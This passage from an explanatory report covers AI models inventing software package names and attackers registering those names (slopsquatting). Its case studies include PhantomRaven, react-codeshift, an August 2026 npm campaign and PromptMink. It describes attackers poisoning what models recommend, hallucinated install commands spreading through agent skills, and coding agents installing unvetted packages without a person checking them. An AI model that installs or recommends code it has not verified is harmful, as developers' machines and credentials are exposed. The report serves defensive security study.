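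Larger models were not much safer. The four smallest accepted every false npm and Rust name, and the five largest accepted 85%. Most of that improvement comes from MiniMax-M3, which accepted half, while the other four large models averaged about 94%. The larger models were far better than the smaller ones at recognising impossible algorithms, so reluctance to refuse difficult requests can't alone explain these results. A model can learn from textbooks that an algorithm is impossible, but no text lists all the packages that nobody has published.

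These percentages are rough because each category contains only 6 to 20 requests, and each model answered each request once. Dasu and colleagues also ran the smaller models in compressed form and the larger ones at full precision, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size.

Djire and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind on their eight small models. They collected 1,000 Python and 1,000 JavaScript package names that other models had invented, and told the eight models to install and use them. In Python, 66% to 80% of the packages in the answers were invented. A low rate on ordinary prompts offered little protection. Mistral-7b invented 12.4% of its Python packages on ordinary prompts and 65.6% in this test.

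One small test found a lower rate. Raj and Sahu gave Llama 3.1 8B ten prompts that each named a made-up package. The model used the exact name once, switched to a similar but doubtful name three times, and switched to real packages six times. In the test by Djire and colleagues, 71.4% of the same model's Python packages were invented. Ten prompts are much weaker evidence than a thousand, but the wording may also matter, because Djire and colleagues explicitly told the model to install the package.

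Averaging these figures with rates from ordinary use would be misleading, because the result would depend mostly on how many trick prompts the researcher included. DeepSeek V3.2 appears in both kinds of test. In Churilov's study, 0.81% of its JavaScript answers contained an invented package. When Dasu and colleagues asked it for nonexistent npm packages, it complied every time. Its combined rate would therefore be about 11% in a JavaScript test with one false-name prompt in ten, and about 50% in a test with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt.

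The two rates also measure different risks. The ordinary rate measures how often a model introduces a false name that an attacker might have registered, while the false-name rate measures how often it fails to correct a mistake that came from somewhere else. Estimating the risk to users from the false-name rate would require knowing how often people ask for packages that don't exist, which none of these studies measured.

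### Which newer models remain unmeasured

No published study seems to have measured package invention in the models released since Churilov's test. *3DCodeEdit* lists several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July), Claude Opus 5.5 (September), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May) and Gemini 4 Argon (October). It also covers Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-6.1-sol. No published study seems to have measured Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, though both were already available in April. The gap is wider for prompts with a false name, because Dasu and colleagues tested no commercial models.

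Older results don't reliably predict how often current models invent package names. The lowest rate barely changed between 2024 and early 2026, which is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models get better at programming in general. But newer models often reason at length before answering, and Churilov mostly tested models without this reasoning.

The limited evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. MiniMax-M3, the model that best resisted false package names, reasons at great length, but it sometimes reached its output limit without giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B also reasons before it answers, but it failed on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size and doesn't reason first. Many people use the newest models inside coding agents, which can look up a package before installing it.

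## Do models invent the same names again, and do different models agree?

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if a model later gives it to someone else. Models often repeat the names they invent. In a test of models from 2024, 43% of invented Python names reappeared all ten times researchers repeated the prompt. Different models also invent some of the same names, and five newer models had 104 in common.

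Two models could have the same mention-level rate of invented names but differ in how often they repeat a name. Suppose each invents a package name 1,000 times a day. The first never uses the same name twice, so an attacker who registers yesterday's names catches nobody today. The second uses the same ten names 100 times each, so an attacker who registers those ten catches everyone who installs the packages it invents.

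### Repeating the same prompt

Spracklen and colleagues randomly picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. They did this only for Python and with four of their 16 models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B). They then counted how many of the ten answers contained the original invented name. They report that 43% of the names came back every time, 39% never did, and 58% came back more than once. The other rows of this table follow by subtraction:

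| Times the name came back in ten reruns | Share of names |
|---|---:|
| Ten | 43% |
| Two to nine | 15% |
| One | 3% |
| None | 39% |

Most of the names were therefore either very stable or one-offs. The 43% is a fairly good guide to how likely a name is to return after an attacker has seen it once. It doesn't measure the share of all the names a model might invent, because a name has to appear once before anyone can test it, and stable names are more likely to appear.

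The test may overstate how stable the names are in ordinary use. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default. In their main experiment, Spracklen and colleagues had the open models write code at 0.7, but they used 0.01 for the follow-up questions that supplied nearly all the package names. At 0.01, a model gives almost the same answer every time. Spracklen and colleagues don't state the settings for the rerun test. If they kept the same ones, the low temperature could explain why some names came back all ten times.

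Another of their experiments suggests that low temperature isn't the whole explanation. They changed the models' settings to rule out unlikely words, which should reduce errors from random choices, but the share of invented packages didn't fall and on average rose slightly. Many invented names therefore seem to be the model's most likely answer, which it will tend to repeat. Randomness does add other errors. For OpenAI's models, the rate of invented packages rose only a little between temperatures of 0 and 1, then sharply between 1 and 2, where GPT-3.5 reached 31.8%.

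Lanyado had run a smaller repetition test for his 2024 follow-up. According to *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he randomly chose 20 questions that had produced invented packages and prompted each of four models 100 times. Google's Gemini Pro invented packages most often, but Cohere's Coral repeated its inventions most. So the model that invents packages most often isn't necessarily the most useful to an attacker.

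Both tests repeated a question word for word, but two developers with the same problem will usually describe it differently. Churilov's 2026 data gives some evidence on whether names recur across different prompts, because he ran each prompt only once per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 605 different names, and about 935 of its answers contained at least one. On average, each name must therefore have come up in answer to at least 1.5 different prompts. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, also found that the same invented repository and skill names recur across differently worded requests and across models.

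No published study seems to have repeated the ten-run test on newer models. Churilov collected only one answer per prompt, which can't show whether a model invents the same name when asked the same question again. In 2026, Djire and colleagues still cited the 2024 study on this point.

### How much two models overlap

In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Spracklen and colleagues found this surprising because their models included three from the GPT series, four CodeLlama models and three from DeepSeek, and models in the same family presumably share much of their training data. Real packages were spread much more evenly across the models.

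The 81% understates overlap among the most common names, which are the ones an attacker would choose. It gives a name that appeared once the same weight as a name that appeared a thousand times, and a name that appeared once can't have come from two models. The study's Python results add up to 192,643 invented mentions of 76,489 distinct names, or about 2.5 mentions per name, so a large share of the names must have been rare. Spracklen and colleagues note that only the most common names came from more than one model.

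Churilov measured overlap between pairs of models with Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = names that both models invented ÷ names that at least one of the two invented

The similarity between two models' lists of invented names is 0 if they share no names and 1 if the lists are identical. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest similarity. Together they invented 1,005 different names, and both models invented 344 of them, so their similarity is 344 ÷ 1,005 = 0.342. The mean for the ten possible pairs was 0.219, and the lowest was 0.173, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

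The shared portion of an average list is larger than these values, because their denominator counts every distinct name on either list. The DeepSeek and GPT lists have 1,005 distinct names between them. Counting the 344 shared names twice, once for each list, gives 1,349 entries, or about 675 per list on average, so the shared names make up 51% of an average list. By the same calculation, a pair with the mean similarity of 0.219 shares about 36% of an average list. An attacker who collected invented names from one model would also have many of the names another company's model invents.

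Two runs of the same model would also produce different lists, so it helps to compare agreement between models with a model's agreement with itself. In the 2024 rerun test, 43% of names returned in all ten reruns, 15% in two to nine and 3% in one, which gives a name an estimated 46% to 57% chance of returning in any one rerun. The 51% agreement between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini is about the same as the 2024 models' agreement with themselves. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from repeating single prompts and the other from comparing whole lists.

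Churilov can't tell whether DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlap so much because they learned from some of the same data or because they have similar naming habits. Sharing a developer doesn't seem to be enough to make two models overlap heavily. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similarity of only 0.176, the second-lowest value he reports.

Raj and Sahu got a different impression from two of Meta's Llama models. In 85 cases where Llama 3.1 8B failed their package check, they passed the prompt to Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed in 71, often with the same names. This is weak evidence of overlap, because many of the prompts were traps and they counted any failure on the same prompt, even if the names differed.

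For Rust, Zheng and colleagues calculated the overlap among six models separately for names of real Rust modules and for all other names. The average Jaccard similarity was about 0.44 for the module names and 0.16 for the others. The 0.16 figure is more relevant because the module names aren't really inventions, and some of the code that used them was probably correct. About 75% of the other names appeared in only one model's output, close to the 81% for Python in 2024.

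### The 104 names that all five models invented

Churilov found 2,282 distinct invented names. All five models invented the same 104 of them, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Exactly four models invented another 128.

The 104 names are less than 5% of the distinct invented names but account for 2,699 of their 6,363 mentions, or 42%. Each appeared about 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for each of the other names. Some of that gap arises because the list includes only names with at least five mentions. Attackers can't register some of the 104 names because the registries' rules block them.

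Churilov sorted the shared names into three groups:

| Group | PyPI names | npm names | All names | Mentions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In an npm scope that an organisation owns | 0 | 4 | 4 | 148 |
| One edit away from a registered package | 49 | 5 | 54 | 1,571 |
| Other | 39 | 7 | 46 | 980 |
| Total | 88 | 16 | 104 | 2,699 |

An npm scope is a prefix, such as `@ember/`, under which only its owner can publish. The four names in the first group all belong to Ember, a framework for building web applications. Ember includes modules with names like `@ember/service` in its main package and doesn't publish them separately. A line of code that imports one of these modules may be correct, but an instruction to install it is certainly wrong. These four names account for 148 of the 209 npm mentions. Without them, the five models share only 12 npm names, mentioned 61 times in total, so almost all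 of the agreement is on Python names.

Churilov removed 26 names from the Python part of the list because they were correct import names of real packages. He removed only 54 such names across all his data, so all five models had used nearly half of them. By contrast, all five models gave only 5% of the Python names that he still counts as invented. As in the Rust study, models agree far more often on names that exist somewhere than on names that don't. Churilov's table of import names covers only common packages, so a few of the 88 names left in the Python part could also be correct.

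The prompts may also have caused some of the agreement, because all five models received the same ones. Some of the machine-written tasks name a library, such as one that asks for code that "imports the PyGlove library". If a task refers to a real library by an informal name, all five models can copy that name into an install command without sharing any error. Churilov doesn't report how many of the 104 names appear in the prompts.

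### How similar the names are to real ones

The "one edit" in the table refers to Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into another. "Cat" and "cart" are one edit apart, and "cat" and "dog" are three apart. Spracklen and colleagues measured the distance from each of their invented Python names to the nearest real package:

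| Distance to the nearest real package | Invented names | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 or 2 | 10,263 | 13.4% |
| 3 to 5 | 29,025 | 37.9% |
| 6 or more | 37,207 | 48.6% |

Secondary accounts differ on these figures. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, 2025) correctly gives them as 13%, 38% and nearly half. Blaine describes 51% of the names as pure fabrications, 38% as conflations of real names and 13% as typos, which adds up to 102%. The 51% isn't in the study. The study's 13% and 38% classes do add up to 51.3%, but they contain the names closest to real packages, so they are the least like pure fabrications.

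The labels are also a problem, because edit distance can't show where a name came from. `cv2` and `opencv-python` are 11 edits apart, though they refer to the same library. A name made by joining two real ones will usually be far from both, so conflations would mostly fall in the class of six or more edits. Spracklen and colleagues also go too far when they write that names ten or more edits apart probably have no common theme.

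Just over half of Churilov's 104 shared names are one edit from a registered package, while only 13.4% of the 2024 names were within two edits. The two figures cover different sets of names, so they don't show that invented names have become more like real ones. The 2024 figure covers every distinct Python name that any of 16 models invented, including a great many rare ones, while Churilov's covers only names, on two registries, that all five models invented. Such shared names are probably shorter and plainer than most, and short, plain names tend to be spelled similarly to real ones.

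The registries have also grown. Spracklen and colleagues put PyPI at 573,000 packages, and by July 2026 it had about 857,000 names, so any given name is now more likely to be close to a real one. In earlier versions of his paper, Churilov counted names within two edits of a real one, but he dropped that limit because 81 of the 104 names met it, which he thought was not very informative. To find out whether invented names have changed, someone would have to compare all the names from both years with the same registry list.

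Zheng and colleagues found that 41% of the non-module cases in Rust were within two edits of a real crate's name and 86% were within five. About a third lacked a hyphen that the real crate's name has, which they attribute to models writing names in the wrong style. But their four examples of this are all lower-case versions of real Rust type names, which programmers write without hyphens, so the extraction program probably misread correct code in many of these cases too.

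### Why these names?

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work arguing that models hallucinate in general because training teaches them to produce likely text and not to admit uncertainty. This could explain why a model that doesn't know a package's name invents one, but not why five models from four companies invent the same one.

Spracklen and colleagues tested two more specific explanations in 2024, deleted packages and confusion between programming languages. Together, these account for at most a tenth of the invented Python names. The true share may be lower, because npm, the JavaScript registry, has millions of names and some invented Python names will match one by coincidence.

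Churilov suggests that models invent the same names because AI companies train them on much of the same public text. Tutorials, forum posts and documentation often call a package by an informal name or by its import name. The huggingface-cli case fits this explanation, since the models used the name of a command as the name of a package. Similarly, ChatGPT gave Lanyado a nonexistent package name for ArangoDB, a database system whose official JavaScript package is called `arangojs`.

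The high agreement on import names supports this idea, because it shows that models from different companies pick up the same names from public text. The low overlap between Anthropic's two models is evidence against its simplest version. If shared text were the main cause, two models from one company should agree more than models from rival companies. But Anthropic may have trained the two on different data, and rare names that appear by chance lower the similarity of any pair.

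He also suggests that models carry naming conventions too far. In one of his examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger` while writing code for OpenTelemetry, a set of tools for monitoring software. The name follows the same pattern of exporter, type of data and destination as a real package in the same answer, `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. Only the owner of the `@opentelemetry` scope could register the invented name. A model that has learned the pattern can produce a convincing name for any combination, whether or not the package exists.

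A third possibility, which Blaine's word "conflations" implies, is that a model joins parts of two real names. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done this when it gave `@js-bits/coverage-istanbul-loader`. The scope `@js-bits` exists and Istanbul is a real tool for measuring test coverage, but no package has the full name. An overextended convention could also explain this example, so it is hard to identify a cause from the name alone.

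Nobody seems to have tested any of these three explanations directly, and more than one could apply to the same name. Spracklen and colleagues call the causes an open question. They suggest studying the mix of training data and how models split words into pieces before processing them.

Spracklen and colleagues found that ignorance is unlikely to be the full explanation. They showed four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three models answered correctly more than 75% of the time, while CodeLlama called most of the names valid. The three successful models evidently had some information about which names were real but didn't use it when recommending packages. The researchers suggest that a model implicitly understands its own patterns of error. But GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better on other models' names than on its own, so it may simply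 have recognised which names looked unfamiliar.

Searching a public collection of training text for the 104 shared names would test the first explanation fairly directly. If tutorials and forum posts often use those names, the models probably copied them. If the names hardly appear, the models more likely built them from patterns, and cleaning up the training text would do little to stop models from producing them.

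## Have attackers registered names that models invent?

Between April and November 2026, at least one attacker registered an npm package name that models had already invented and published malware under it. But no published case documents a complete attack, in which someone installed malware because a model had made up the package's name.

A complete case needs evidence that a model invented the name, that the package registered under it was malicious, and that someone installed the package because a model had suggested it. The attacker doesn't need to have found the name by querying a model, because a developer who installs a malicious package on a model's advice faces the same harm however the attacker chose the name.

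| Case | A model invented the name | The package was malicious | Someone installed it because of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli`, Lanyado's 2024 test | Yes | No | Probably |
| PhantomRaven, about 330 npm packages, 2025–26 | Not shown | Yes, though the author calls it research | Not shown |
| `react-codeshift`, an npm name, January 2026 | Probably | No | Probably, a few times |
| Nearly 800 npm packages, August 2026 | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
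| Near miss at the software firm Softjourn, August 2026 | Plausible | Reported without an analysis | No |
| One npm name in Churilov's registration study, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

### react-codeshift

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, registered `react-codeshift` on npm on 14 January 2026, as he describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Nobody had ever published a package under that name. He thinks a model combined the names of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

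Eriksen had been looking for `npx` commands that pointed to missing packages. npx comes with npm and runs a package's program, downloading the package first if the machine doesn't have it. He began in July 2025 with the documentation of packages on npm. In December he extended the search to GitHub, where `react-codeshift` came up repeatedly.

He traced the name to a single change that added 47 agent skills written by a language model to a public repository on 17 October 2025. An agent skill is a downloadable file of instructions that tells a coding agent how to do a task. At least two of these skills told the agent to run `react-codeshift`. By January the name was in 237 repositories. About 100 were direct copies that kept the file in its original place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

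So the 237 repositories contained an instruction to run the package but did not download it, contrary to some later accounts. 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies"), a Taiwanese news article, reports that 237 repositories automatically downloaded the package within weeks of its registration, and that coding agents had repeatedly written the name into code. But the name was already in those repositories when Eriksen registered it, and it got there because people copied one file, so a model may have invented it only once.

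The case therefore provides little evidence of how often models repeat a name. It shows that a name can reach many users without a model repeating it, as long as people copy the file that contains it.

The package had about 74 downloads on its first day and 12 in total over the next five days. Eriksen says a package nobody wants gets 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and security scanners on the first day and none afterwards, so he attributes the 12 to agents following the skills. This is plausible, but a person could have run the command by hand, or a scanner could have downloaded the package late. He also didn't test whether a model would produce the name again, but the name first appeared in a batch of model-written files, which is fairly good evidence that a model invented it. The package was an empty placeholder and harmed nobody.

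### PhantomRaven

In October 2025, Koi Security reported 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 total downloads and named the campaign PhantomRaven. The packages looked almost empty, but during installation npm fetched a second package from the author's server, and that package collected information about the machine.

Other firms found more packages. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 two days after Koi's report. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 published between November 2025 and February 2026. *PhantomRaven Wave 5*, from the security firm Mend.io, lists another 33, the latest from 26 April 2026. If the lists don't overlap, the total is 330, including the packages Koi reported.

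Koi Security says that the author chose names that models hallucinate. One of its examples is `unused-imports`, which npm has since taken over. The real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an add-on for the code checker ESLint. Koi doesn't show a model giving this or any other name on its list. It reports finding other packages that depended on PhantomRaven packages, and describes their developers as victims of AI recommendations. The dependencies are evidence that somebody used the names, but not of where those developers got them.

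A person could easily come up with the same names. ESLint has long let developers leave the `eslint-plugin-` prefix out of its configuration files, so many of them see `unused-imports` in their own settings. Anyone who copies that into an install command asks for the wrong package. Misal and Raj explain part of the second wave in much this way, as a bet that developers would type a package's name without its prefix, though they also call the strategy slopsquatting. A model that has read thousands of configuration files could make the same mistake, so we can't tell from the name alone whether it came from a person or a model.

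Some of the other names point to dependency confusion instead. Misal and Raj identify two as names of a company's private packages. Sonatype found a package whose version number jumped from 1.0.3 to 99.0.0, a typical sign of that attack. Sonatype doesn't mention models inventing names. It says the packages it found were "brandjacking" companies such as Adobe and Airbnb, or posing as servers that connect AI models to tools.

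The author's explanation also fits dependency confusion better. In March 2026 the author contacted Misal and Raj and said the packages were research, meant to prove to companies that outsiders could get code into their build systems, and possibly to earn rewards for reporting it. Birsan had been paid for the same kind of report.

Misal and Raj had first objected that nothing in the packages identified them as research, that their author kept switching accounts, and that the code collected far more than it needed to prove an installation. They softened their wording after the exchange. They also report that no passwords or other secrets appear to have left the affected machines, whereas Koi Security had described the theft of npm tokens and GitHub credentials. *PhantomRaven Wave 5*, however, treats a comment in the code about security testing as an attempt at plausible deniability. Some of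 the packages it lists appeared after the package author's message to Misal and Raj.

Whatever the motive, PhantomRaven's code secretly sent developers' email addresses and system details to a stranger, who could have changed the code at any time to take more. It's reasonable to call that malicious, but PhantomRaven is poor evidence that criminals are making money from names that models invent.

The 86,000 downloads are also weak evidence. Sonatype calls them "potential victims", but at Eriksen's rate of 60 to 100 automatic downloads per new package, the 126 packages would have collected roughly 7,600 to 12,600 on their first days. That number would be higher if the author released several versions of each. The remaining downloads include an unknown number of repeat installations by build systems.

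The figures for individual packages have the same problem. `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas suggests that these came from model recommendations, projects that already included the package, or old documentation. Durnas works for Aikido, which sells protection against such packages, but says the company can't prove what the attackers intended by the names they chose.

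### The August 2026 campaign

Over 48 hours in early August 2026, someone published hundreds of malicious packages on npm. The first report on the campaign, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, counts 788. When a program loads one, the package downloads further software that gives the attacker control of the computer, on Windows, macOS or Linux. The packages have no install script, so npm's new default of blocking such scripts doesn't stop them.

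The only evidence that models invented the names is one sentence in that report, where OpenSourceMalware writes that the packages "appear to use" either slopsquatted names or randomly generated ones. The difference matters because there is no particular reason to expect a model to give a randomly generated name. OpenSourceMalware doesn't describe asking any model for package recommendations, and it identifies no victims.

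The doubt disappeared in the headlines. OpenSourceMalware's own title calls the campaign slopsquatting outright, and Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, tells French readers that nearly 800 packages exploit AI hallucinations. Gridinsoft's *NUL1DROPPER npm Malware Runs When a Package Is Imported* is more careful. It describes some of the names as random and others as resembling plausible AI suggestions, and it warns that the link to Russia rests on circumstantial clues. (Gridinsoft also clears up a confusion over the malware, which news reports variously call NUL1DROPPER, WEL1DROPPER and Flooding Dropper.)

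A good rival explanation is that many of the August names imitate the internal packages of payment companies. OpenSourceMalware suspects that the campaign grew out of an earlier one called Moika, because both imitate telemetry software, use similar file and server names, and focus on Russian banks and mobile payments. The Hacker News (2026) describes Moika, which put more than 250 packages on npm that spring, as a dependency confusion campaign. If the same people were behind both, they may have used the same method in August.

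The package that OpenSourceMalware analyzed fits this explanation fairly well. It posed as a software kit for mobile checkouts and carried the version number 35.6.9, which is very high for a package from a two-day burst of uploads. But it also came with instructions for developers on how to load it, which dependency confusion doesn't need, since the victim's project already lists the package by name.

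Churilov's five models had invented 536 different npm names in April, more than three months before the campaign. By November people had registered only three of those names, so at most three of the campaign's 788 packages used names from his list. This is weak evidence against slopsquatting, because he used general programming prompts and the attackers may have asked models about mobile payments. But the campaign evidently didn't draw much on the names that models invent when answering general programming questions.

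### The near miss at Softjourn

Later in August, The Register reported that a coding agent had nearly led an engineer at Softjourn to install malware, a story retold in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026). The agent recommended a package the engineer hadn't used before. Softjourn requires its staff to check any package an AI recommends, so the engineer looked up the source code on GitHub, found a repository a few days old with almost no downloads, and did not install the package.

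A package whose repository is only a few days old can't have been in the model's training data, so an agent working from memory must have made the name up. But many coding agents can also search the web, and this one may have found the package there. Churchill doesn't say whether it had searched, and doesn't name the agent or the package.

It is also uncertain whether the package contained malware. Churchill writes that an attacker had registered the invented name and filled the package with malicious code, but gives no analysis of that code. A new repository with few downloads is a good reason not to install a package, but it doesn't show that the package is malicious, because every legitimate package starts out that way too.

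### Real packages that attackers promote to models

An attacker can also publish a package first and then try to get models to recommend it. In that case the model hasn't invented the name, because the package already exists, though news reports sometimes treat this as slopsquatting.

The clearest example is PromptMink, a campaign uncovered by the security firm ReversingLabs. VPN Central's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* reports that a February 2026 change to a cryptocurrency trading program, co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus, added a package that looked legitimate. That package depended on a second one designed to steal secrets. 張 links the campaign to a North Korean group and says the attackers wrote their documentation to get models to recommend the packages.

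PromptMink comes closer to having a documented victim than any of the slopsquatting cases. A real project added malware in a change that a model helped write, but it isn't clear whether the model or the human developer chose the package.

The two attacks need different remedies. A model that remembered every package name perfectly would never invent one, but it could still recommend an attacker's package if it had read good things about it. An attacker who promotes a package can choose its name and audience, but has to get the promotion in front of the model. One who relies on invented names is limited to the mistakes models make.

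Sometimes the false name comes from llms.txt, a file that many websites now use to give AI models information about the site. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* reports on an Israeli start-up that scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors and other large companies. On 120 of the sites, nearly 2%, such a file pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names by publishing packages that reported back when a machine ran them, and the first report arrived within an hour. This is good evidence that an unclaimed name in one of these files attracts installations quickly. But nobody has shown that models invented those names. A company's staff might have misspelled a package or listed one that they never published.

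### How many invented names get registered?

Individual cases can't show how common the practice is, because security firms write about the names that turned out to be interesting. Churilov instead took the 2,282 names that his five models had invented in April 2026 and checked how many were registered by 7 November.

The answer was 25, or 1.1%, in about six months. Of these, 22 were on PyPI and three on npm. They divide as follows:

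| What he found under the name | Names |
|---|---:|
| A published package whose contents he didn't inspect | 22 |
| Malware, since removed by npm | 1 |
| An empty placeholder, described as a name reservation | 1 |
| A package with no code in it | 1 |

So the number of malicious packages among the 25 could be from one to 23. Churilov classified the packages from the registries' records and downloaded only the one with no code. He doesn't guess at anyone's intentions, because researchers and defenders also register names.

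The number might even be higher than 23, because the study leaves out packages that PyPI has removed as malicious. Their creation dates are no longer available, so the study classes their names as unknown. A malicious package that appeared on PyPI in June and was removed in July would therefore not be among the 25.

The study also has no baseline for ordinary registrations. People publish new packages every day, and many choose short, descriptive names like the ones models invent. Some of the 25 may belong to developers who thought of the same name independently. To find out how many, someone would have to track a set of equally plausible names that no model had invented. The same doubt applies to the one confirmed piece of malware, because attackers who publish packages by the hundred will sometimes use an invented name by accident.

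If models mention 1,000 packages and 4% of the mentions are invented, that makes 40 invented names. If people register 1% of those names within six months, the expected number of registered names is 0.4, or one for every 2,500 package mentions. Counting only confirmed malware, at a rate of one name in 2,282, the expected number falls to about 0.02, or one for every 57,000 mentions.

These figures are rough, mainly because the 1% counts every distinct name once, while users meet some names far more often than others. In Churilov's data, a name that all five models invented came up about 15 times as often, on average, as one of the other names, so an attacker who registers it can expect to reach about 15 times as many people. If attackers concentrated on the most common names, the danger to users could rise greatly while the share of registered names stayed near 1%.

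The calculation also leaves out every name that somebody had registered before April 2026. PhantomRaven, for example, would be almost entirely missing from it.

### Names with a malware history

Some of these older registrations carried malware. Churilov found that at least 23 of the names his models suggested had once hosted malicious packages. Thirteen are the npm names whose packages npm has replaced with placeholders. The other ten are on PyPI. Their packages are gone, but a public database of malicious packages still lists them, with record numbers from before 2026. He doesn't include two more npm names that have malware records but whose packages had been unpublished.

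The malicious packages existed before the models gave their names in Churilov's test, so the models may have learned the names from text about those packages, including security firms' published lists of malware. Or the attackers and the models may have arrived at the same names independently, because both produce names that sound like real packages. Attackers may also have been collecting names from models for years, but the matches don't prove it. If a model trained before the malware appeared gives the same name, that would be much better evidence that the name was invented by a model before an attacker used it.

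Churilov calls these names natural targets for slopsquatting, since models still suggest them after the registries have removed the malware. The 13 npm names pose little danger for now, because npm holds them and a developer who installs one gets a harmless placeholder. The ten PyPI names are safe only if PyPI prevents anyone from registering them again.

### Did publishing the names attract registrations?

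Researchers who study invented names usually keep their lists private so that attackers can't use them. Churilov could test whether this precaution makes a difference because one of his lists became public by mistake. The list, which contained the names that all five models invented, was public from 30 April 2026 until November, while the rest of the invented names remained private. If attackers had used the list, people should have registered more of the published names than of similar unpublished ones.

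He wrote down his plan for the comparison before he checked the registries. The published group had 104 names, 13 of which he had also printed in earlier versions of his paper. He chose the 128 names that exactly four of the five models had invented as the main comparison group, because these were the most similar to the published names. He then compared only names of similar length and frequency, which left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

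None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). Across all the names, the rate was about 1% in both groups (1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 others).

This doesn't show that publishing a list is safe, because the test could detect only a very large effect. About 1% of names get registered without being published, so the 87 published names should include about one registration even if publication has no effect. If publication tripled the rate, they would include two or three, a difference that chance alone often produces. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, publication would have had to raise the rate from 1% to about 10.5%, or roughly nine of the 87 names.

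Churilov also reports a 95% confidence interval of −6.9 to +2.5 percentage points for the difference, and concludes that it rules out an increase of more than 2.5 points. That limit still allows for a large effect, since an increase of 2.5 points on a rate of 1% would mean that publication more than tripled registrations. The limit also depends on the two registrations in the comparison group. When he compares all published names with all unpublished ones, the interval extends to +4.2 points.

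Attackers may not have seen the list. The archived copy had only 20 downloads, and Churilov knows of one public copy of the repository that contained it. Attackers also had little need for the list, because they could have made a similar one themselves. Querying all five models with his pipeline cost about $1,160.

The one published name that somebody registered was among the 13 printed in the paper, and the registration came 47 days after the name appeared there. This is at most weak evidence that people pay more attention to a paper than to a file in a repository, because a single registration would fall among those 13 names by chance one time in eight, and the package was the one with no code in it.

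## What changes when a coding agent fetches or installs the name itself?

A coding agent runs a language model in a loop with tools, so it can edit files and run commands, including install commands. This can both reduce and increase the danger from invented names. The agent can look a name up before using it, and if the name doesn't exist, it gets an error and can try something else. But if somebody has registered the name, there is no error, and the agent may download and run a stranger's code before any person has read the name.

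In a 2026 test, agents working on ordinary programming tasks tried to install an invented package about 1% to 3% of the time. Mistakes were far more common when a user asked for a recent GitHub repository or an agent skill by its short name. The agent then had to supply part of the address itself, and for recent repositories it nearly always got that part wrong unless it searched the web first.

### What error messages correct

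Suppose an agent tries to install ten invented packages, and an attacker has registered one of them. Nine commands fail, and the agent reads the errors and finds real packages instead. The tenth command succeeds, so the agent gets no warning of the only mistake that could do harm. Recovering well from errors therefore saves the user time but doesn't protect against slopsquatting.

An agent's response to a failed install may even add to the risk. If it guesses another name, it may keep guessing until it reaches one that somebody has registered. No published study seems to have measured how often agents do this.

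Sean Park, a researcher at the security firm Trend Micro, describes a similar experience in *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding* (2025). He asked OpenAI's Deep Research agent for a small web application, and the code crashed when he ran it. ChatGPT told him to fix the error by installing a package that wasn't on PyPI. Park typed the install command himself, and it failed. He notes that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, can run such commands on its own in automatic mode.

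People sometimes catch a bad package before installing it. The engineer at Softjourn looked up the package that an agent had recommended and decided against it, but nobody makes that check if the agent installs packages unasked. Some installers prompt for confirmation, but an agent can give it. Eriksen expects agents to answer yes when npx prompts them before downloading a package, as he thinks most people would.

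### How often agents try to install invented packages

Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless Yet Harmful*, measured this in three agent programs. For the baseline, they gave each agent an ordinary skill about Python programming from a public marketplace. The results are in percent:

| Agent program | Named an invented package | Proposed installing one | Ran the install command |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
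| Claude Code | 2.02 | 2.91 | 3.33 |
| OpenCode | 1.12 | 0.00 | 1.05 |
| OpenHands | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.11 |

The last column can be higher than the others because the researchers used a separate set-up for each measurement. The percentages would correspond to one to three cases in about 90 runs, so the differences between the agents could easily be due to chance.

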